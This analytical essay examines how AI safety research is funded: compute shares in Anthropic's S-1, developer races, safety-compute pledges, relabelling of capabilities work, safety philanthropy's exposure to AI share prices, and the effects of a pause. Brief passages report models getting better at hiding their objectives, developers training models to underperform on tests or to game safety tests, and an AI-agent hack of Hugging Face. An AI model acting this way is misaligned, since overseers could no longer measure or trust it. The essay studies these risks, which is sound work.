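Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, filed on October 26, contains unusually detailed information about the company's compute. Gan calculates from its accounts that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent from January to June 2026, so at least 73 percent went to other uses in those six months. Because that share is above 64 percent, Gan concludes that any extra safety compute should come from capabilities research.

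The conclusion is less certain than it looks, because the 73 percent also covers free users, Anthropic's internal use and safety research. If the total is exactly 73 percent and those uses take more than 9 percent of compute spending, capabilities research gets less than 64 percent. Safety research alone would take about 4 percent if its share of research compute matched the July estimate. Gan accepts that the true research share could be below the tipping point.

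The accounts help show how much Anthropic spends on safety compute. The lower of the two earlier estimates, $0.7 billion a year, assumed that research and development took only 30 percent of compute spending. Paying customers take 27 percent or less, so under that assumption free users and other internal use would have to take more than 40 percent. That makes the higher estimate, $1.4 billion, seem more likely.

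The prospectus has less information about safety spending. Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool that it assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". It also says it has delayed releases and limited access to new models so that safety measures could keep up. Those delays cost it revenue, which a measure of safety spending would not include.

Anthropic says that customers have historically wanted more compute than it had, and that it is "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that Anthropic values an extra unit of compute for research more than the revenue it would earn from customers. If so, customers already get less service for the sake of research, and it would be odd for Anthropic to cut their share further before looking elsewhere for safety compute.

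Anthropic also warns investors that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a further warning that models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may make it harder for Anthropic to measure how well aligned they are. Extra safety compute might then produce less reliable knowledge than Gan's model assumes.

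Government policy can also make safety commitments expensive. Nolan reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts.

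Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who closely read Anthropic's filing for *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but doesn't plan to slow down by itself, because it thinks any slowdown has to cover the whole industry. He says its core business plan is to have AI develop better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The law requires Anthropic to balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of its directors. Neither the legal duty nor the trust guarantees safety research any particular share of compute.

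### What competition does to the split

Gan's model has only one developer, and the 12-month limit represents its rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, instead models a race. According to Gan, companies in that model choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety, or a planner chooses for them.

A hypothetical race between two developers, A and B, shows how competition can change the way they divide their compute between speed and safety. A developer earns $100 billion if it puts all its compute into speed and $50 billion if it puts in half, but neither earns anything if there is a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe equals the average of the shares of compute that A and B put into safety.

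| | A's safety share | B's safety share | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | A's expected profit | B's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each chooses for itself | 33% | 33% | 33% | $22bn | $22bn |
| A commits to 50% | 50% | 25% | 38% | $19bn | $28bn |
| A rule holds both to 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | $25bn | $25bn |

When the developers choose separately, each gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger. If A then commits half its compute to safety, B can risk going faster, and its response cancels half of A's increase in safety compute. A loses $3 billion and B gains $6 billion. Under a rule that covers both, they earn more than they did without one, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is highest.

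The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, and a developer that cares about safety for its own sake would choose a higher share. But the example shows how a company could sincerely support an industry-wide minimum and still refuse to adopt it first. It also suggests that one company's voluntary pledge will raise the industry's safety compute by less than the amount pledged.

### Pledges, calls and minimum shares

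OpenAI made the best-known pledge in July 2023, when it promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to align AI systems much smarter than people. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and never gave it the promised amount.

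Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have shrunk as a share of the company's compute, because it covered a fixed amount. If OpenAI's total compute tripled every year, that amount would be about 7 percent of the total after one year and less than 1 percent after three. In a company growing this quickly, a pledge has to cover future compute to keep its share of the total.

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A budget covers salaries as well as compute, and safety research is often less compute-intensive. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays Anthropic's caveat that, for this reason, the share of its compute used for safety doesn't measure its total safety effort. A developer could meet a budget target by hiring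 researchers but leave them short of chips, or meet a compute target by running experiments that nobody has time to analyze.

The AI Futures Project proposes a law requiring companies to reserve at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capabilities. Companies could also donate the safety compute to outside nonprofits. The safety minimum would start at around 5 percent and rise once the government had worked out how to enforce it. Starting low would limit the damage if companies spent all of the safety compute on capabilities.

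The table puts the different targets on a common basis, assuming that research and development takes 55 percent of compute, as it does at the start of Gan's model.

| Target or estimate | Share | What it is a share of | Rough share of all compute in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | Less than 1% |
| Bengio and co-authors, 2024 | At least 33% | Research and development budgets | 18% |
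| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 25%, after a lower start | All compute | 25% |
| Anthropic's estimate for one week in July 2026 | 6% | Research and development compute | 3% |

Compared with the starting shares in Gan's model, the AI Futures Project's minimums would move 45 percentage points of compute out of capabilities research, with 20 going to safety and 25 to customers. Under Gan's equations, development would then take about 33 months instead of 18, a delay of about 15 months, which exceeds the 12-month limit. But the AI Futures Project expects the safety research to advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on capabilities research would. Including that effect, development would take about 28 months, and the delay of about 10 months would be within the limit.

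The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal, a temporary pause, could require developers to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Compliance would be easy to check, but developers would have no compute left for their own safety research. The group would like to add a minimum amount of compute for safety research, but notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capabilities research.

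Governments haven't gone nearly this far. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to monitor their models and have independent auditors assess their controls. As Gan notes, the accord sets no minimum for safety compute.

A minimum share can also raise the percentage of compute that goes to safety while reducing the amount. A developer that expects to earn less from each chip may buy fewer. But if the minimum tripled safety's share from 5 to 15 percent, safety research would lose compute only if the developer's total compute fell by more than two thirds. Gan assumes that the total doesn't change, which is reasonable for a year or two because developers sign compute contracts well in advance. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's existing compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

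### Relabelling capabilities work as safety

The easiest way to meet a safety minimum is to relabel existing capabilities work as safety. A developer with 50 percent of its compute in capabilities and 5 percent in safety could reclassify a fifth of its capabilities work and report 40 and 15 percent. Safety's reported share of the two combined would rise from 9 to 27 percent, even if the developer ran no new experiments.

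A developer could often report more safety compute without lying. Training a model on people's preferences makes it both safer and more useful, so a developer could count all of that training as safety. It could also count the compute it uses for monitoring, or choose safety projects mainly because they improve its products. Anthropic's 6 percent estimate already relies on best-effort labels, according to Gan, and developers would have a much stronger incentive to label work as safety if compliance with a law depended on it.

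Companies could also manipulate the customer share. A developer could sell model access to an outside firm, have the firm generate training data with it, and buy the data. The compute would appear to serve customers while contributing to the developer's next model. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

Its main answer to relabelling is to require developers to publish the results of all research done with the safety compute, and nearly all the code. If a developer used that compute for capabilities research, its rivals would benefit too, and outsiders could spot blatant violations.

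Publication weakens the incentive to relabel but may not remove it. Suppose the law requires a developer to spend $10 million on compute for published research. A capabilities project would be worth $5 million to the developer even after rivals had copied the method, while a safety project would be worth $1 million. Since the developer must spend the $10 million either way, it prefers the capabilities project. Publication removes the incentive only if helping rivals would hurt the developer enough to make the safety project the better choice.

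It could also make safety research less useful. Developers might keep their newest models and methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, so researchers would study systems unlike the ones that matter most. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions for code that reveals how a model is built, and let researchers ask auditors for more exceptions. Alternatively, auditors could check each project's purpose in private and estimate how much the project would improve the developer's best models.

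Auditors would need far more access than outsiders usually get. Cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or serving customers, but not whether a training run is for safety research. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations, give them about as much access as its internal risk teams have, and let them check measures such as its compute allocation.

Even then, the public may have to trust the auditors without seeing their evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other AI developers. A government auditor could see the same records without publishing them, but it would need staff who can recognize disguised capabilities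 research. Whistleblowers could help, particularly if the penalties for cheating were severe.

Regulators could also check whether capabilities slow down as they should. In Gan's model, a real cut in the research share from 50 to 40 percent slows progress by about 11 percent at any given date and capability, while relabelling has no effect. An 11 percent difference would be very hard to detect because progress is fast and uneven. A cut to 5 percent would slow progress by more than two thirds, and regulators would easily notice if that didn't happen. Relabelling is therefore probably easiest to hide under small minimums, which governments are also most likely to try first. A developer might fake a slowdown by training its models to do badly on the tests, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could expose this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks.

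## What happens to safety philanthropy when AI companies lose value?

Safety researchers outside AI companies rely mostly on grants. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to misbehave. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to analyze the breach. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that this kind of expertise clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy.

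Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. This describes the next wave of donations much better than it describes Redwood's grant from Coefficient Giving. Most of the money for the next wave is still in shares of Anthropic and OpenAI, while most of what Coefficient Giving has given away came from a Facebook fortune.

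### From a share to a grant

Before AI shares can fund safety work, their owners must be free to sell or donate them and choose to do so. A foundation or fund then receives the shares or cash, decides how much to give away each year, and chooses between AI safety and other causes, such as malaria.

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. The table shows what the main Anthropic holdings meant for charity were worth at that price, based on figures in Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*, some of which are TechCrunch estimates.

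| Holder | Value | What could delay or stop the money | What is known about the safety part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders (80% of their shares) | $112bn | They can't sell most shares for up to a year, and can revoke the pledge | Recipients undecided |
| Anthropic's employees, with company matching | $66bn | Most can't sell for up to 180 days | Each employee decides |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | No timetable for grants | Mainly for other causes |
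| OpenAI Foundation | $130bn to $220bn | It plans to give $1bn in 2026 | Part of one of three programs |

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation program. The company matches the shares they pledge three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones.

The two values for the OpenAI Foundation's stake differ because they assume different valuations of OpenAI. Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, puts the 26 percent stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, puts it at about $220 billion, which implies about $850 billion. The lower figure matches investors' valuation of OpenAI in October 2025, so it is probably out of date.

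Early investors Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). They can't take the stake back, but it still loses value when Anthropic does, unless the nonprofit has sold it. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

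### How much of the $40 billion would go to safety?

Berger told Smith that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection builds on Ransohoff's estimate of about $370 billion in new assets. It assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI both go public and that donors spend 10 percent of their charitable assets each year. The $40 billion covers every cause, including global health and animal welfare.

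Berger was more cautious in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich. He said both the assets and the spending rate were highly uncertain because they depend on two potentially volatile companies. Reich pointed out that the wealthy have tended to give only 1 to 1.5 percent a year, which would be $4 billion to $6 billion on $400 billion of assets. The comparison is loose because Reich's rate seems to refer to everything rich people own and Berger's to money already meant for charity. But even if share prices never fell, donors who paid out 5 percent, the usual minimum for a private foundation, would give half as much as Berger projects.

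Many employees may put their shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them recommend grants later, with no deadline. Reich thinks much of the money will stay in these accounts. Berger replied that such funds pay out about 20 percent a year on average, but Reich noted that some accounts pay out almost nothing.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the share that goes to AI safety. Berger expects historically large increases in giving for AI safety but gave no figure. Coefficient Giving is on track to give $2 billion in 2026 across about a dozen causes. Bradley Olson reports that Anthropic intends to keep its safety and interpretability research inside the company and use the Public Benefit Fund for other causes, such as helping workers who lose out to AI.

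The OpenAI Foundation's recent grants also go mostly to other causes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 local nonprofits that will share $50 million.

Giving 1 percent of the $40 billion to safety would add $400 million a year, and giving 5 percent would add $2 billion, at least twice what all philanthropists probably spend on AI safety in 2026. Even a small share of the new money could make safety research much more dependent on AI share prices.

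### How much of a fall in share prices reaches grants?

Pass-through is the percentage by which a funding source shrinks when the value of AI companies falls by one percent. If AI companies lose 50 percent of their value and a donor's grants fall by 25 percent, the pass-through is 0.5.

Suppose a government announces a pause and AI shares lose half their value. Each donor in the table had $1 billion before the announcement. The figures leave out donations and later investment returns.

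| Donor | Grants before | First year after | Third year after | Pass-through by third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds only AI shares and gives 10% of their value | $100m | $50m | $50m | 1 |
| Sold all AI shares before the announcement and gives 10% of the cash | $100m | $100m | $100m | 0 |
| Endowment with 30% in AI shares, gives 10% of its average value over three years | $100m | $95m | $85m | 0.3 |

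The endowment does better than the first donor because it owns other assets, and the three-year average spreads its loss over time. Spending a fixed percentage gives no protection by itself, since an endowment that held only AI shares would eventually have to halve its grants too.

A donor who spends very little of a large fortune may not have to cut anything. The OpenAI Foundation's planned $1 billion is less than half a percent of a $220 billion stake. If the stake lost half its value, the foundation could still afford to double its grants. But if it had to pay out 5 percent a year, as Berger expects it eventually will, the same fall would cut its required minimum from $11 billion a year to $5.5 billion.

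Pass-through can also exceed 1. Suppose an employee owns $4 million in shares, wants to keep $1.5 million for a house and retirement, and plans to donate the other $2.5 million. If the shares lose half their value, only $0.5 million is left to donate. The donation falls by 80 percent, so pass-through is 1.6. If the company matches donated shares three to one, the total falls from $10 million to $2 million. Employees who have already made a binding donation can't cut back this way, but the founders could, because their pledge is revocable.

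The value of charitable pledges has already changed greatly since Anthropic listed. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and fell as low as $75.61 three trading days later. That fall cut the value of the founders' pledge from about $151 billion to $102 billion. By December 4 the price had recovered to $91.88 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026). These swings can have changed hardly any grants, because most of the owners couldn't yet sell. A fall that lasts until they can sell would affect grants far more.

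The timing of a regulatory signal affects how much money safety philanthropy loses. If a pause were announced before the spring of 2027, most employees would still own nearly all their shares. A year or two later, many would have sold some and put the money into other investments, so the same announcement would cost charities less.

Donors who own no AI shares may react too. Pollard reports that Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion partly because it expected much more money for such work later. Berger also wants to spend faster as AI wealth arrives. If that wealth disappeared, it would make sense to spend more slowly so that the existing money lasts. Safety grants could then fall even before the date when Anthropic employees had planned to start making them.

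Even with a high pass-through, safety research may have more money after AI shares fall than it has today. Suppose philanthropists now give $0.7 billion a year to AI safety, of which 20 percent depends on AI shares, and AI wealth then adds $2 billion a year. The pass-through rises from 0.2 to about 0.8. If AI shares later lose half their value, grants fall from $2.7 billion to about $1.6 billion, which is still more than twice the original amount. The fall would do the most damage to organizations that had hired staff expecting grants to stay at $2.7 billion.

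### What happened when FTX collapsed

AI safety has lost a major donor before. In February 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes, such as preventing pandemics. On November 10, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honor many of its grants. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy the next day.

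Some organizations also lost money they had already received, because the bankruptcy estate could try to recover it for FTX's customers. The Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, a group of charities that worked on many causes, agreed to repay about $27 million. A fall in AI shares wouldn't normally put past grants at risk like this. FTX's case involved fraud, for which Bankman-Fried was sentenced to 25 years in prison.

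Other donors offered emergency help within weeks. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants. But it paused most new commitments in AI safety and related fields for about a month while it worked out how much more selective it had to be. Its main donors had also lost money, because shares in Facebook's parent company fell by about two thirds in 2022.

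Replacement funding could also be much smaller than the original. The Future Fund had offered prizes of up to $1.5 million each for arguments that changed its views on the future of AI. Open Philanthropy held a similar contest in 2023, with $225,000 in total prizes. There seems to be no public count of the share of lost safety grants that other donors replaced, so it is impossible to say when the gap closed. The hundreds of millions of dollars that the Future Fund might have given in later years had no obvious replacement at the time.

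The collapse of FTX was in some ways easier for safety philanthropy to withstand than a pause would be. It ruined one donor, while AI companies became more valuable soon afterward. FTX's estate sold the Anthropic stake that FTX had bought for $500 million for about $1.3 billion in 2024, though the money went to creditors. A pause could make the Anthropic donors, the OpenAI Foundation and any other donors with AI shares poorer at the same time, so fewer of them could replace the lost funding.

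A nonprofit director told Pollard that people in effective altruism, the movement that produced many early safety donors, learned from FTX to avoid depending on a single funder. Coefficient Giving has since found more donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that Coefficient directed more than $200 million in 2025 from people other than her and Moskovitz. But more donors reduce the risk only if their wealth comes from different sources. Relying on ten Anthropic employees is hardly safer than relying on one if they all still hold Anthropic shares, because a fall in the share price could reduce what all of them can give.

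### What could make up for the loss?

Government budgets don't depend directly on AI share prices, and a pause would probably happen only if politicians were already worried about AI. Governments might then pay for more safety research, as European governments did during the dispute over GM crops. But they now spend little on it, and Berger told Smith that their AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. More money wouldn't help much until the institutes could hire people to use it.

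Donors may also give more when AI risk is in the news. An accident that led to a pause could both lower share prices and persuade new people to donate. There is little sign of this so far. Despite the recent attention to AI, the largest safety donors of 2026, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, are mostly people and organizations that had supported the field for years.

Money that donors have already given and converted into cash is a more dependable reserve. Donor-advised funds usually sell donated shares soon after they can. Reich complains that money sits in these accounts for years, but that delay would let donors keep making grants after AI shares had crashed. The grants might also pay for more research. AI companies compete with nonprofits for researchers, often by offering shares, so a fall in share prices would make nonprofit jobs more attractive. It might also make compute cheaper.

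It also matters which company loses value. A rule that moved customers from OpenAI to Anthropic might leave total charitable wealth unchanged but increase the money for safety, since Anthropic's executives favor Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. A rule that hurt Anthropic alone would reduce that money. The two companies' values can diverge from the rest of the industry's. On November 23, the Nasdaq rose by roughly 6 percent while Anthropic's shares fell by 1.4 percent.

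### Does election spending displace research grants?

Pending regulation gives people who care about AI safety another use for their money. Safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on US races in the 2026 election cycle, according to an analysis reported in October in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The donors included researchers at OpenAI and Redwood. Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, though the $48 million may include some of that money.

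Much of this spending was a response to the other side. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums), started in 2025 with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives who opposed AI regulation. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began donating after seeing its early fundraising. He worried that politicians would be afraid to speak about AI.

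By October, pro-safety PACs were gaining on Leading the Future. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it raised nothing in the third quarter and had spent only $28.4 million. In the same week, a new safety PAC announced $4 million in spending, and Public First gave another $3 million to a group backing Scott Wiener, the California legislator who wrote SB 1047.

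If donors spent the whole $48 million in 2026 and would otherwise have given it all to safety research, philanthropic research funding, roughly estimated at $0.3 billion to $1 billion, would have been 5 to 16 percent higher without that spending. The amount diverted from research is almost certainly smaller, because Eliosoff might have given nothing to AI safety if Leading the Future hadn't existed, and a company that pays for political campaigns may take the money from its lobbying budget.

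The law also keeps charitable money partly separate from election money. US charities, including private foundations and the sponsors of donor-advised funds, can't spend money on election campaigns, and Anthropic has ruled out using its Public Benefit Fund's shares for politics. Election spending therefore competes mainly for money that people haven't yet donated to charity. That amount could become large in spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees will be free to sell their shares, although the tax deduction and the company's matching shares will give them good reasons to choose charity.

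Researchers could test whether political donations displace safety research grants by matching public records of political donations with lists of people who fund safety research. If donors' research grants fell in the year they first gave to a campaign, relative to those of similar donors who made no political donations, the campaign donations probably displaced some of the grants. The test would miss anonymous grants, and it wouldn't measure the benefit to safety research if the candidates won and voted to fund it.

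## Would a pause cut safety funding more than capabilities funding?

A pause on training more capable AI models could cut safety funding more than capabilities funding, because it would lower the value of the companies that pay for much of today's safety research. It could also shift resources from capabilities to safety, because developers would have chips and researchers that they could no longer use to build better models. The outcome depends on what the pause forbids, how long it lasts and what developers have to do before they can resume.

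### From an open letter to speed limits

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer stopped. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of an online debate about pausing AI, reports that the debate's organizers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people thought developers would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway.

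In 2026, people inside the AI industry revived the idea of a pause. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes how AI is taking over much of the work of building its successors, and argues that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic expects that it would join a pause if other developers near the frontier also paused and everyone could verify it. It thinks a pause by one company would accomplish much less and would mainly change who leads. Fortune (2026) noted that the call came as Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public. In July, more than 1,200 AI workers at companies including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing down (Nolan, 2026).

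In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly and spend the time they gain on alignment. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he doesn't want to halt training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law that would instead include speed limits meant to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement.

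Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks this is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. In his view, nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align AI much smarter than people, so making the risk very small would take many years.

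### What exactly would stop?

A cap on training runs is the most common form of pause. Governments would forbid training any model with more than a set amount of compute, and enforce the limit by tracking advanced chips. Developers could still sell their existing models, train smaller ones and look for better methods.

An infrastructure freeze stops the construction of new data centers. New York, for example, has stopped construction of large ones for a year. Developers can still use existing chips to train whatever they like.

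A full stop would end all research meant to make AI more capable, including small experiments. Its supporters worry that a dangerous model could deceive the regulators who test it, or cause a catastrophe during the test. A full stop is the hardest kind of pause to enforce. *Pause For Thought* points out that methods and chips keep improving, so somebody could eventually train a dangerous model on ordinary computers.

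A cap or a full stop leaves developers with chips they can't use as planned, so compute for other purposes, including safety research, should become cheaper. An infrastructure freeze, by contrast, makes compute scarcer as customer demand grows, and safety researchers would have to compete with those customers for it.

### How safety research could lose more

Safety research gets most of its money from the industry that a pause would restrict. By the rough totals for 2026, developers pay for about two thirds of it. Philanthropy will also depend more on AI shares once Anthropic's founders and employees can sell theirs. A pause could hurt other donors too, because roughly 40 percent of the stock market has ties to the AI build-out, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

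However, capabilities work depends on the same companies for money, and a pause would remove the reason for the work as well as its funding. Investors pay for training because they expect the developer to sell a better model. Customers can keep paying for the existing model, so a developer whose share price has halved might still have most of its revenue. Safety funding would fall by a larger percentage only if managers cut it first or if the pause left most capabilities work untouched.

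Safety research could also lose its urgency. Some of it exists to get the next model ready for release, and without a release date managers can put it off. Donors may decide that the danger has receded and turn to other causes. After the moratorium on recombinant DNA, the US government took more than four years to propose a program to study the risks. But the alarm that led to the pause could bring in money for safety, and there is little evidence on which effect would be stronger.

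In the 2023 debate, the AI researcher Nora Belrose raised a different objection, that alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on. She thought that theoretical work done before such models existed had led the field into dead ends. Another participant, Daniel Filan, replied that some of that work had correctly anticipated the direction of modern research. *The Checklist*, an older essay by an Anthropic researcher, gives a similar reason for staying close to the frontier: the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology.

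This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense then, and compares studying alignment in 2023's models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. If he is right, researchers have enough to study for a year or two. The objection would become stronger again in a ten-year pause.

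Belrose also predicted that governments would require approval for safety research, to check that it didn't make AI more capable. If a project takes nine months and approval adds three, a team that can't work on anything else while it waits will finish a quarter fewer projects a year. Its budget would stay the same, so the loss wouldn't appear in any measure of funding.

Finally, capabilities money could move to projects that a pause doesn't reach. Belrose expected the least safety-conscious researchers to work for laboratories in countries without a pause, perhaps remotely. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 conversation between a supporter of pausing and a contributor to Anima Labs who goes by antra, adds that few people outside the leading developers now research new training methods, because they expect the leaders to find such methods first. Antra thinks a serious threat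 of regulation would scatter this research across many hidden projects.

Such projects would probably be small compared with the billions of dollars that frontier developers spend openly, but even a small project could discover a cheaper way to train powerful models. Anthropic also warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Officially reported capabilities spending could therefore fall sharply while the danger fell much less.

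### How safety research could lose less, or gain

A developer that can't train its next model has to find other work for its chips and staff. Some capabilities researchers could switch to alignment or interpretability without much retraining, because they already know how the models work. This would ease the shortage of safety researchers, which money alone can't quickly fix. But the developer could also sell the compute to customers, let its contracts lapse or prepare for the end of the pause, so the freed resources won't automatically go to safety.

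Funds are more likely to go to safety research during a pause if that research is the way to end it. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hopes for voluntary slowdowns until the industry has agreed on "shared safety bars". Suppose a better model would earn a developer an extra $500 million a month. If $1 billion of safety research would get the developer permission six months sooner, the research would bring in $3 billion.

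But the developer wants permission, and knowledge is only one way to get it. If it could pass the same test by spending $50 million on training its model to do well on similar tests, it would do that. Research that looks for unknown dangers is even less attractive, because a discovery could prolong the pause. The developer would have good reason to fund tests it expects to pass instead. Amodei warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* that overly prescriptive laws could amount to "safety theater", with tests that waste time without making anyone safer.

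Independent evaluators could help, but only if their findings have consequences. Amodei compares the outside evaluators he has invited into Anthropic to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. He also notes that Amodei wasn't concerned enough to delay Anthropic's public offering.

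In the 2026 conversation, the supporter of pausing imagined alignment becoming "hugely funded" before any major slowdown. Antra expected lobbyists and businesses threatened by AI to capture the rules instead. Antra said that even a 50 percent chance of good regulation would leave a 50 percent chance of regulation that permanently damaged alignment work. These percentages are illustrative, and the conversation was informal. But the supporter became more wary of a pause, and thought that a good one would need a detailed plan before a crisis created the demand for it.

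Chris Koopman and Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, which opposed earlier calls for a pause, argue that freezing a technology prevents people from learning how to govern it. They say that AI safety has improved through deployment (Koopman and Frazier 2026). This is a better argument against banning the use of AI than against capping training, because under a cap hundreds of millions of people would keep using existing models and developers would keep learning from the failures.

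### Would a pause protect the leading companies?

In the summer of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google calling for a pause. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, compares the idea to India's License Raj, a system of business permits that favored large companies with lawyers and friends in government. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports a similar criticism, that a slowdown among the largest developers could entrench them just as others are trying to catch up.

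If this is right, the companies that pay for most safety research would face less competition and could afford to keep funding it. But they might also feel less pressure to make their products safe enough to win customers.

The claim fits an infrastructure freeze better than a cap, because a freeze protects whoever already has the most chips. A cap set at the level of today's best models would hold back only the leaders, letting everyone else catch up and compete on price. Leading developers would lose revenue as well as share value, putting their safety budgets at greater risk. A cap with expensive licensing rules could let a few large rivals catch up while keeping start-ups out.

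The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes Sanders's proposal for a different reason. Londoño (2026) argues in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* that people who defend computer systems need frontier models to stay ahead of attackers, and that a pause would let attackers catch up. Companies might then spend more on cybersecurity, but little of that money would go to safety research.

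### A simple calculation

The arguments are easier to compare with numbers. If V is the percentage fall in the value of AI companies, and each source has a share s of safety funding and a pass-through p (its percentage fall for each percent that AI companies lose), then

fall in safety funding = V × (s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃ + s₄p₄).

The table uses the high estimates for 2026. The pass-through values are assumptions. The value for developers is 0.5 because they could keep much of their revenue but would find it harder to raise money. The value for philanthropy is 0.2 because most current safety donors made their money outside AI.

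| Source of safety funding | Annual amount | Share | Assumed pass-through | Loss if AI companies lose 10% of their value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety compute | $4.3bn | 66% | 0.5 | $215m |
| Philanthropy | $1.0bn | 15% | 0.2 | $20m |
| Venture capital for safety start-ups | $1.0bn | 15% | 1 | $100m |
| Governments | $0.2bn | 3% | 0 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$6.5bn** | | | **$335m** |

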